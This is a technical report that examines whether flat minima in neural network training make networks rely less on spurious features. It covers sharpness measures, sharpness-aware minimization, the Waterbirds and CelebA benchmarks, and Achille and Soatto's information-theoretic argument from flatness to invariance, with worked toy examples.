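# Whether flat minima in neural network loss landscapes yield robustness to spurious correlations

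## Flat minima, spurious correlations and the proposed link

A neural network is a function controlled by many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs miss the correct labels on a fixed set of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights reach a loss close to zero. These settings can behave quite differently on new data.

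A flat minimum is a set of weights where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, a small change raises the loss steeply. Researchers have linked flatness to accuracy on new data since the 1990s. This report examines the narrower claim that a network at a flat minimum relies less on spurious features, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when the data change. The usual example is grass, which predicts the label "cow" because it appears behind most photographed cows.

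### Measuring sharpness

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the weights, written L(w). At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so the shape nearby depends on the second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the valley along a set of perpendicular directions.

Two common measures of sharpness come straight from this matrix. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Another measure needs no second derivatives. It is the largest rise in loss that any step ε of length at most ρ can produce:

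max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

For example, suppose a network has only two weights, and three different loss functions each have a minimum at w = (0, 0) with zero loss. The loss around each minimum is a simple bowl.

| Minimum | Loss around it | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst rise within ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½(w₁² + 0.1w₂²) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.005 |
| B | ½(100w₁² + w₂²) | 100 | 101 | 0.5 |
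| C | ½(60w₁² + 60w₂²) | 60 | 120 | 0.3 |

Minimum A is flat by every measure. B and C are both sharp, but which is sharper depends on the measure, because B has more curvature in its steepest direction while C has more curvature in total. Real networks have millions of directions, so different measures can easily rank their minima differently. Rescaling the weights can also change all of these numbers without changing the network's outputs.

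### Fewer bits for a flatter minimum

The classic reason to prefer flat minima is that their weights take fewer bits to describe. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, pointed out that the weights at a sharp minimum need high precision because a small rounding error ruins the fit, while many weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely. They drew on the minimum description length principle, which holds that a model with a shorter description tends to do better on new data.

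*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, an earlier conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, quantified this. The method fixes a tolerable error and finds the largest box around the weights inside which the error stays tolerable. If Δwᵢ is half the length of the box along weight i, the description takes −Σ log Δwᵢ bits, up to a constant. In the example above, with a tolerable loss of 0.01, the box around minimum A extends 0.1 along the first weight and about 0.32 along the second, which comes to 5 bits. The box around B extends 0.01 and 0.1, which comes to 10 bits.

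Their training algorithm searched for large boxes. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a point's x-coordinate exceeded zero, given 200 noisy training examples. Over ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the lowest possible error rate, while the flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it. The search also removed the y-coordinate from the network. This is the behaviour one would hope for with a spurious feature, but the y-coordinate had no link to the label even in the training data, so the network lost no useful information by ignoring it.

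### Sharpness-aware minimization

Most recent experiments change flatness through a method from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

minimize over w: [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)] + λ‖w‖²

The bracket equals the loss at w plus the worst-rise measure of sharpness, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. An exact search for the worst point in the neighbourhood would be too expensive at every update. SAM instead treats the loss as locally linear, in which case the worst point lies straight uphill at distance ρ. Each update then has two steps:

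1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w and climb to w̃ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w̃, go back to w, and apply it there: w ← w − η∇L(w̃), where η is the learning rate.

At w = (0.01, 0.1), near minimum B, the ordinary gradient is (1, 0.1). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's ascent step moves the weights to about (0.06, 0.105), where the gradient is about (6, 0.105). The gradient SAM uses is therefore about six times as large as SGD's along the steep direction and almost the same along the shallow one.

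SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues gave the networks trained without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data, and SAM still performed better. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced one standard network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. They motivated the method with a bound on a network's error on new data, and this bound grows with the worst loss in the neighbourhood. Both the bound and the CIFAR-10 test concern data from the same distribution as the training set.

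Even there, the role of flatness is disputed. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, cite several studies in which sharp minima generalize well or flat ones generalize poorly, and they look for an explanation of SAM's benefits other than flatness. A gain from SAM therefore does not necessarily come from flatness.

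### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in training and still predicts it after the data distribution shifts. Most of the evidence on how networks behave when they can use either a spurious feature or a core one to predict the label comes from two image datasets.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, but in the test set each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. Bird type is the core feature and background is the spurious one. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

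CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. Here the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. This correlation occurs naturally in the photographs.

Each pairing of a label with a value of the spurious feature defines a group, so both datasets have four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, usually one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks to convergence and found that average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. Training accuracy therefore didn't reveal the problem, which is one reason a property of the loss landscape around the solution,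 such as its flatness, seems attractive as a warning sign.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which features decide the network's output, while probing error measures how well a feature can be read from the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that reaches the final layer. To compute probing error, Springer and colleagues freeze the network and train a linear classifier to predict one chosen feature from the representation, using data in which all combinations of features are equally common. The probing error is this classifier's error on held-out images. For networks trained with SGD on Waterbirds, it was 11.7% for bird type and 21.8% for background. A network can have a low probing error for the core feature and still fail in the worst group, because its final layer may give the background too much weight.

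### Simplicity bias

A common explanation for why a network would use the background when the bird is visible is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to use the simplest feature that suffices and neglect the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to build a decision boundary with the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature that needs only one piece is simpler than one that needs four.

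Their best-known test stacks two pictures into one image. The upper half is a handwritten digit, zero or one, and the lower half is a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appear above cars and ones above trucks, so either half is enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly, but all four used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use. In a further experiment on synthetic data, small networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though more complex features in the same data were always right.

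Shah and colleagues then hypothesize that spurious features in real data are simple, which would explain why networks rely on them. This step is weaker than the experiments before it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Their own definition covers networks with a single hidden layer. The probing errors on Waterbirds also count against the hypothesis, since the background is harder to read out than the bird. Those networks had already trained on a large collection of object photographs, which may have made birds easy for them, so a feature's simplicity seems to depend on the network's starting weights.

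### Three meanings of "generalizes better"

Writers on flat minima often say that they generalize better, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

The most common claim about flat minima is that they give lower error on new data from the same distribution as the training set. Testing on such data cannot detect a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A network could classify them by shape, number of white pixels or location, and all three rules would also work on new images made the same way. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned location.

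A broader claim is that flat minima lower error after any shift in the data. The usual test is DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the remaining one. A good score need not show robustness to spurious correlations, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven datasets the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about an image's label. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label differs between domains. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), also treats generalization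 to new domains as the wider problem and spurious correlations as one threat within it.

The remaining claim, and the one at issue here, is that flat minima reduce reliance on a spurious feature. A change that lowers same-distribution error can increase that reliance. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their CelebA network with a much stronger penalty on large weights, its average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the network generalized better. A weight penalty differs from flatness, but evidence that flat minima lower average error likewise doesn't establish that they reduce reliance on a spurious feature.

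### From flatness to robustness

Some researchers already build on the link. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery*, sort unlabelled images into classes when only some classes have labelled examples. They argue that large pretrained networks favour particular visual patterns and so pick up spurious correlations in the unlabelled images. To counter this, they add a sharpness penalty with the same two-step update as SAM. They reason that a network which performs well over a wide range of weight settings cannot rely too heavily on specific patterns, and that flat regions make it less sensitive to small perturbations of the input.

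The reasoning is plausible but loose. Replacing the lake behind a bird with a forest is a large change to the image, so insensitivity to small noise would not obviously help. Peng and colleagues also want the penalty to reduce overfitting to wrong labels, which could explain better results on its own.

More careful versions of the argument lead to two opposing predictions, both based on the idea that flat minima take few bits to describe. The first is that weights holding little information yield a representation that drops whatever is irrelevant to the label, a step supported by theorems, and so the network is robust. The second is that such weights encode a simple rule, and since the simplest rule that fits the training data often uses the spurious feature, the network is prone to shortcuts. Both can seem right for Waterbirds, where the background has no bearing on what makes a bird a waterbird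 but predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images.

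## The information-theoretic argument from flatness to invariance

The theorems behind the first prediction come from Achille and Soatto (2018), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, first posted in 2017. They argue that the weights at a flat minimum hold little information about the training set. When the weights hold little information, the representation the network computes from a new input also holds little information about that input. If that representation still holds everything the input reveals about the label, it can hold little information that is irrelevant to the label.

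Ordinary training only penalizes wrong answers on the training examples. If the argument is right, training that reaches a flat minimum makes the network insensitive to irrelevant factors as a side effect.

### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a label that is equally likely to be any of ten classes has 2.30 nats. The conditional entropy H(y|x) is the average uncertainty about y that remains after one observes x. Mutual information is the amount by which observing x reduces the uncertainty:

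I(x;y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Total correlation extends the idea to the components of a single representation z = (z₁, z₂, …):

TC(z) = Σ H(zᵢ) − H(z)

Two components that both record the result of the same coin flip have a total correlation of 0.69 nats. If all components are independent, the total correlation is zero, and Achille and Soatto call the representation disentangled.

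Here x is the input, y the label, z the representation, w the weights and D the training set. A nuisance n is a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, so I(n;y) = 0. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the input's information about the label, so I(z;y) = I(x;y), and it is invariant to n if I(z;n) = 0. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that either property is trivial to get alone. A copy of the input is sufficient and a constant is invariant, but it is hard to get both properties at once on inputs that the network has never seen.

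### A training loss with a price on information

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network can lower this loss by learning how labels depend on inputs or by memorizing the labels. Achille and Soatto split the loss into four terms to separate these effects. The only term that is subtracted is the information about the training labels that the weights hold beyond what the true data distribution explains. Training can therefore reduce the loss by memorizing labels, which increases this term.

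Adding the term back would remove the incentive to memorize. However, computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model in the first place, as Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, a companion paper that restates the theory. They penalize all the information in the weights instead:

loss = cross-entropy summed over the training set + β I(w;D)

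The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat of information. The penalty falls mostly on memorization, because the information needed to describe the data distribution levels off as the training set grows, while memorizing labels takes a fixed amount for every new example.

This objective adapts the information bottleneck, an older method for finding a representation z that minimizes H(y|z) + β I(z;x). Achille and Soatto limit the information that the weights keep about the training set, rather than the information that the representation keeps about each input, because researchers can control the former without test data.

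A similar expression appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network whose weights are random draws from a distribution Q. The theory compares Q with a reference distribution P that one must fix before seeing the data. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over draws from Q and grows as Q moves away from P. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives this version for a loss between 0 and 1:

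test loss ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) × [training loss + (λ/N)(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))]

Here N is the number of training examples, both losses are per-example averages, λ is any number above ½ chosen in advance, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from constants, minimizing the right-hand side over Q means minimizing a training loss plus a penalty on information.

Another of McAllester's bounds averages over training sets and uses as its reference P the distribution of weights averaged over all possible training sets. The average divergence from this P is exactly I(w;D), the mutual information between the weights and the training set. Any other P gives a larger average, so a researcher can choose a convenient one and still get an upper bound on I(w;D).

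Suppose a network fits 50,000 training examples with zero loss, so the best choice is λ = 1. If the divergence is 5,000 nats, the bound on the test loss is about 0.20. If the divergence is 150,000 nats, or 3 per example, the bound is 6, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution as the training set, so it doesn't protect against a shortcut. The argument about invariance uses it only to address sufficiency. Researchers can't observe whether a representation is sufficient on future inputs, but a low bound on the test loss indicates that the network's predictions on those inputs will remain accurate.

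### Flat minima and information in the weights

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed numbers. To give them a finite amount of information, Achille and Soatto add noise in proportion to each weight's size. Weight i becomes wᵢ = εᵢŵᵢ, where ŵᵢ is its trained value and log εᵢ follows a normal distribution with variance αᵢ. The reference distribution is log-uniform, meaning that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Under these assumptions the information in the weights is at most

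−½ Σ log αᵢ + C

A weight that tolerates a lot of noise therefore holds little information. The constant C is arbitrary, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge. A log-uniform distribution over all magnitudes cannot be normalized, so only differences between two values of this expression have a clear meaning.

The next step is to choose the noise. More noise lowers the information but raises the loss, and near a minimum the rise depends on the Hessian. For small αᵢ, weight i varies around ŵᵢ with variance of about αᵢŵᵢ², so the expected rise in the loss is ½ Σ αᵢŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i. Adding the price of the information gives the quantity to minimize:

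½ Σ αᵢŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ − (β/2) Σ log αᵢ

The minimum is at αᵢ = β/(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ). Low curvature permits more noise, much as it permitted a larger box in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's calculation. Putting this value back into the expression for the information gives

½ Σ log(ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ/β) + C

The average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. Applying this separately to the squared weights and the curvatures yields the bound in terms of flatness:

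I(w;D) ≤ ½K [log‖ŵ‖² + log‖H‖\* − log(K²β)] + C

K is the number of weights and ‖H‖\* is the nuclear norm of the Hessian, the sum of its singular values. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace. Flatness in this theorem therefore means low total curvature. Halving the trace lowers the bound by 0.35 nats per weight.

Both of Achille and Soatto's papers give the last term in the bracket as K log(K²β/2). The 2 only shifts the result by a constant for each weight, but the K in front of the logarithm cannot be right. The derivation above does not produce it, and for a network with a million weights and β = 1 it would contribute about minus 13 trillion nats to the bound. Unless the weights' norm and the trace were astronomically large, the bound would be negative, which is impossible for mutual information. Removing the extra K fixes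 this and does not change the direction of the result.

Under the theorem, flatness implies low information, but low information need not imply flatness, as Achille and Soatto state. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so any pair of weights whose product is 1 gives the same perfect network. With β = 0.01 and C = 0, two of these pairs compare as follows.

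| Weights | Trace of the Hessian | Information from the optimal noise (nats) | Flatness bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 4.6 | 12.4 |

The second minimum is 50 times as sharp when measured by the trace, but its weights hold the same information. The noise scales with each weight, so the information depends on ŵᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. When one weight grows and the other shrinks to compensate, this product stays the same but the trace changes. A sharp minimum can therefore hold as little information as a flat one, so a high trace alone is not evidence that the later steps of the argument fail.

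### From the weights to the representation

Limiting the information in the weights can also limit the information in the representation, even though the weights summarize the training set and the representation describes a new input. This is because a layer that still works when its weights are noisy has noisy outputs too, and noisy outputs can't carry much detail about the input.

Consider a single layer z = Wx with independent noise on each weight. Given the input, its outputs are then independent of one another, and the definitions of mutual information and total correlation combine into a simple sum:

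I(z;x) + TC(z) = Σ I(zᵢ;x)

This is why the theorem concerns the two quantities together. To calculate one term of the sum, suppose that the layer has many uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variance one, that its weights all have the same noise level α, and that the noise multiplies each weight by 1 on average. For a typical fixed input, the variance of zᵢ is then (e^α − 1) times the sum of its squared trained weights. Across all inputs the variance is e^α times the same sum. Achille and Soatto treat both distributions as approximately normal, which is reasonable for a sum of many small contributions. The entropy of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so

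I(zᵢ;x) ≈ ½ log(e^α/(e^α − 1)) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α))

Call this function g(α). The table sets it beside the information in each weight, again with C = 0.

| Noise level α | Typical change in a weight | Information per weight (nats) | Information per output, g(α) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 131% | 0 | 0.23 |

At low noise, the two columns almost agree, so each output carries about as much information about the input as each weight carries about the training set.

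Achille and Soatto prove that the sum I(z;x) + TC(z), divided by the number of outputs, lies between g(α) and g(α) + c. The gap c is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to one over the number of inputs, so the bound is tight for a wide layer. Because the information in the weights bounds the sum from below as well as above, weights with more information must produce outputs that are less minimal, less disentangled or both. (The companion paper describes g as increasing in α. It has to decrease, since otherwise more information in the weights would mean less in the outputs, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.)

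For a network with several layers the result is much weaker. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so the final representation holds no more about the input than any earlier layer does. This gives

I(z;x) ≤ the smallest value over all layers k of dim(zₖ)[g(αₖ) + 1]

where dim(zₖ) is the number of outputs of layer k. The result is only an upper limit, and Achille and Soatto warn that it may be loose. How loose is easy to work out. The "+ 1" remains even if the weights hold no information at all, so the limit can never fall below the width of the narrowest layer. If that layer has 512 outputs, the formula allows at least 512 nats about the input. A ten-class label needs at most 2.30. For deep networks the theorem therefore shows that less information in the weights lowers a ceiling, but the ceiling stays far above the level at which the representation would have to discard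 its nuisances.

### Why a minimal representation is invariant

The last step is the cleanest, and it applies to any representation, whether or not a neural network produced it. Suppose the label and the nuisance influence the representation only through the input. The representation then holds at least as much information about the input as about the label and the nuisance together:

I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n)

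The last term is the information that z gives about the label to someone who already knows the nuisance. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, this is at least I(z;y), and for a sufficient representation I(z;y) equals I(x;y). Rearranging gives

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the information the representation contains about the input minus the information needed to predict the label. The representation's information about a nuisance n cannot exceed this difference. Achille and Soatto state the inequality for any representation, but it holds only if the representation is sufficient for the label. Otherwise, a constant representation would have a negative upper bound on its information about n, which is impossible.

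For example, suppose an image shows one of two shapes in one of two colours, all four combinations are equally likely, and the label is the shape. The image contains 1.39 nats of information, of which 0.69 concern the label. A representation that copies the whole image has a surplus of 0.69 nats, exactly enough to store the colour. If the representation keeps only the shape, it has no surplus, so it must be invariant to colour even though nobody told the network to ignore colour.

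The inequality shows that a representation with a small surplus must be insensitive to nuisances. The converse also holds, because Achille and Soatto prove that one can always describe the input as a function of the label and a single nuisance that collects everything else. For this nuisance the inequality becomes an equality, apart from a residual no larger than H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label once the input is known. If the input determines the label, the residual is zero, and a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if it is minimal, meaning it keeps the least information about the input that any sufficient representation can.

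Depth may also help. A later layer that receives less information than the earlier layer held, but still keeps everything about the label, must be closer to minimal. A narrower layer or noise between layers can create such a bottleneck, and Achille and Soatto offer this as one reason stacking layers works.

This argument depends on sufficiency, meaning that the network keeps the information it needs to predict the label. If the penalty on information is too high, the network discards some of what it needs and becomes invariant but less accurate. The argument also depends on the strict definition of a nuisance, which a feature that predicts the label in the training data does not obviously meet.

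### Whether ordinary training follows the theory

Most networks train without any explicit penalty on the information in their weights. Achille and Soatto concede that this seems to undermine the theory, but argue that SGD supplies the penalty implicitly. They base this partly on the empirical observation that SGD seems to favour minima where most Hessian eigenvalues are small, and their theorem connects such minima to low information.

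Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) make a more direct argument in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. They treat SGD as producing a distribution over weights, because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient. They prove that SGD minimizes the average of a potential, which is a function of the weights, minus a term that grows with the distribution's entropy. The learning rate and batch size set the strength of that term. Weights that spread over a wider region contain less information about the training set, so the objective has the form of an information bottleneck.

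The potential equals the training loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, and Chaudhari and Soatto find that in deep networks it is far from equal. SGD then trades entropy against a function other than the training loss. A region that is flat in this function need not be flat in the loss landscape, so the proof does not establish that SGD minimizes Achille and Soatto's objective. Their penalty is still a plausible account of what SGD does, but it describes training precisely only when researchers add it to the loss themselves.

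Another difficulty is that the theorems assume noise in the weights, but a trained network normally runs without it, so its output is an exact function of its input. The mutual information between a continuous input and such an output is generally infinite, whatever minimum the network has reached. The quantities in the theorems therefore describe an imagined noisy version of the network.

Achille and colleagues rebuilt the theory in 2019 to deal with this. In their version, a researcher chooses one distribution over weights before seeing the data and another afterwards, and uses the pair as a code for the weights. The information in the weights is the divergence between the two distributions at the best trade-off between code length and loss. The choice of distributions is arbitrary, which they compare to choosing a unit of measurement. The "effective information" in the representation is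 the information about the input that remains when the weights carry noise that the task can tolerate. They report that the new results tighten and extend the 2018 bound linking weights and representation.

Their version also distinguishes two quantities that had both been called "information". Shannon information, the kind defined above, controls error on new data from the same distribution, but nobody can compute it from a single training set. Fisher information measures how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change, and low values correspond to flat minima. Researchers can compute it for large networks, and it governs sensitivity to nuisances, but it doesn't directly limit error on new data. Achille and colleagues connect the two quantities for weights found by a stochastic training method, though only to a first-order approximation.

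Achille and colleagues acknowledge that a code length can rule out memorization only if it is much shorter than the list of training labels, which takes about 115,000 nats for 50,000 images in ten classes. The description of a modern network's weights is usually far longer than that. They therefore rely on how the code length changes with β and attach little meaning to its absolute value.

### Experiments with random labels and occluded digits

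Achille and Soatto first tested the weight-based loss on memorization. They assigned random labels to CIFAR-10 images, so that a network could fit the training set only by memorizing it, and varied β. The theory predicts a sharp change at about β = 1. A network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats per image. Memorizing a label removes this cross-entropy but requires at least 2.30 nats of information in the weights, which the loss multiplies by β. Memorizing can therefore lower the total loss only if β is below 1.

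As predicted, the networks fitted the random labels below a value close to 1 and failed to fit them above it. They stored about 3 nats per image, somewhat more than the 2.30 nats in a label, but only the rough size of this figure is informative because the measure includes an arbitrary constant. The location of the transition is better evidence, since the theory specified it in advance. It supports the account of memorization, but it does not show which features a network would use, because no feature predicts random labels.

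The other experiment measured invariance directly. Achille and Soatto took handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and covered parts of each image with ten squares of 4 × 4 pixels in random positions. The network was trained to label the digit and was not told that the squares were a nuisance. As they reduced the information in the weights, the representation's information about the squares, I(z;n), fell, while its information about the digit stayed the same.

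This result supports the steps from the weights to invariance, and suggests that they work in practice even where the multilayer bound is too loose to guarantee anything. It is weaker evidence about flat minima, because the experiment controlled the information with an explicit penalty and did not vary flatness. The squares were also an easy case for the theory because they appeared at random regardless of the digit, whereas the background in Waterbirds usually matches the bird.

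## Why the argument does not cover most spurious features

Achille and Soatto's theorem concerns nuisances, which by definition are independent of the label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training distribution, so it is not a nuisance and the theorem does not apply to it directly. A minimal representation may still drop the spurious feature, depending on how well the core feature predicts the label.

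### Chance correlations and lasting ones

Achille and Soatto write that invariance keeps a classifier from overfitting to "spurious correlations present in the training dataset" between nuisances and labels. But they assume that nuisances are independent of the label in the underlying distribution, so such a correlation can only be a coincidence in a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If the background of each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images had been chosen by a coin flip, about 50% of the backgrounds would match the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The actual share is 95%, more than 60 standard deviations higher, and it would stay about the same if more images were collected in the same way.

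The background would count as a nuisance under a looser definition, which requires only that n add no information about the label once the whole image is known (I(y;n|x) = 0). Achille and Soatto considered and rejected this definition. If the image determines the label, every variable meets the condition, including the shape of the bird's beak. Their proof also needs n to be fully independent of the label.

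An accurate network can't be fully invariant to a spurious feature. If the representation determines the label, and the label matches the background 95% of the time, the representation contains at least 0.71 bits of information about the background. At best, it contains no information about the background beyond what the label implies.

The occluded-digit experiment did not test this, because the squares appeared at random. In their other demonstration of invariance, Achille and Soatto trained a network to predict 40 attributes of each CelebA portrait, then trained a second network to reconstruct the portrait from the first network's representation. As they reduced the information in the weights, the reconstructions had increasingly random backgrounds and hairstyles but kept hair colour, gender and expression. Gender, the spurious feature in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, was one of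 the 40 labels, so the representation had to keep it.

### One label and two features

A small example shows when minimality removes a spurious feature. Half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds. Each image contains two binary clues, the bird's appearance (the core feature) and the background (the spurious feature). The clues' errors are independent given the label. The table shows how much information each clue gives about the label, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

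| Case | Appearance right | Background right | Appearance alone | Background alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear birds | 100% | 95% | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Blurry birds | 90% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Backgrounds always match | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The argument works when the birds are clear. A representation that copies both the bird's appearance and the background holds 1.29 bits about the image. One that copies only the appearance holds 1 bit and is still sufficient, while one that copies only the background also holds 1 bit but loses 0.29 bits about the label. The minimal sufficient representation therefore keeps the appearance and drops the background. It can drop the background, which isn't itself a nuisance, because the background is equivalent to the label plus an independent error (whether the background mismatches the bird). That error is a nuisance, and the minimal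 representation discards it.

The argument fails when the birds are blurry. The best prediction adds the log-odds from the two clues. Appearance contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, each positive if the clue favours waterbird and negative if it doesn't. The four combinations of clues give different probabilities that the bird is a waterbird: 99.4%, 67.9%, 32.1% and 0.6%. A sufficient representation must distinguish all four, so it must keep both clues.

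The background outweighs the bird's appearance whenever the two disagree, so the network always predicts the class that the background indicates. Its accuracy is 95% on the training distribution but falls to 50% when the backgrounds are random. A network that used only the bird's appearance would score 90% on both. Worst-group accuracy is 0% even on the training distribution, because the network misclassifies every bird on a misleading background. The representation still contains the bird's appearance, so retraining only the final layer on images with random backgrounds would raise accuracy to 90%.

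Stronger compression makes this worse. Dropping either clue removes 0.58 bits of information about the image, but dropping the background loses 0.30 bits about the label, while dropping the bird's appearance loses only 0.12. As the penalty on information rises, it therefore becomes worthwhile to discard the core feature, the bird's appearance, and keep the spurious one.

If the backgrounds always match, the two clues are the same variable in the training distribution. Either one gives a minimal sufficient representation, and no quantity computed from that distribution can distinguish them. The choice then depends on which feature the network and its training method favour. In Shah and colleagues' example of stacked digits and photographs, the networks used the digit, which was the simpler feature.

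The label in Waterbirds comes from the bird itself, as it does with the clear birds, but a network has to estimate the type of bird from pixels and can get it wrong. Springer and colleagues' probing error for bird type, for example, was 11.7%. The less reliable a network's estimate of the core feature is, the more its situation resembles the one with blurry birds, where the background adds useful information.

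### Disentangling correlated features

Achille and Soatto also argue that low information in the weights favours disentangled representations, whose components are independent. But the bird and the background are correlated, so minimizing total correlation works against storing them in separate components, which would let a classifier ignore the background. With clear birds, two components that match the two clues each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is 1.29 bits, so their total correlation is 0.71 bits.

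Total correlation is zero if one component encodes the bird and the other encodes whether the background matches it. It is also zero if the first component encodes the background instead of the bird. Both representations contain the same information, and minimizing total correlation does not favor the one built around the core feature.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, found the same problem in trained networks. They studied variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, called latents, and learn to reconstruct the image from them. The standard versions assume that the latents are independent. They prove that if the true factors behind the images are correlated, such a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its latents mix the factors, because a model that separated them would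 also generate combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

They trained 4,260 models on artificial images and controlled the correlation between one pair of factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. They then scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the latents. When size and angle were most strongly correlated, that pair scored 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs. Without the correlation, both figures were 0.08. In some models, one latent followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and another followed deviations from it, much like the "does the background match" component in the example. The effect was smaller on the two other image collections, where the most strongly correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20, against 0.13 and 0.16 for the uncorrelated pairs.

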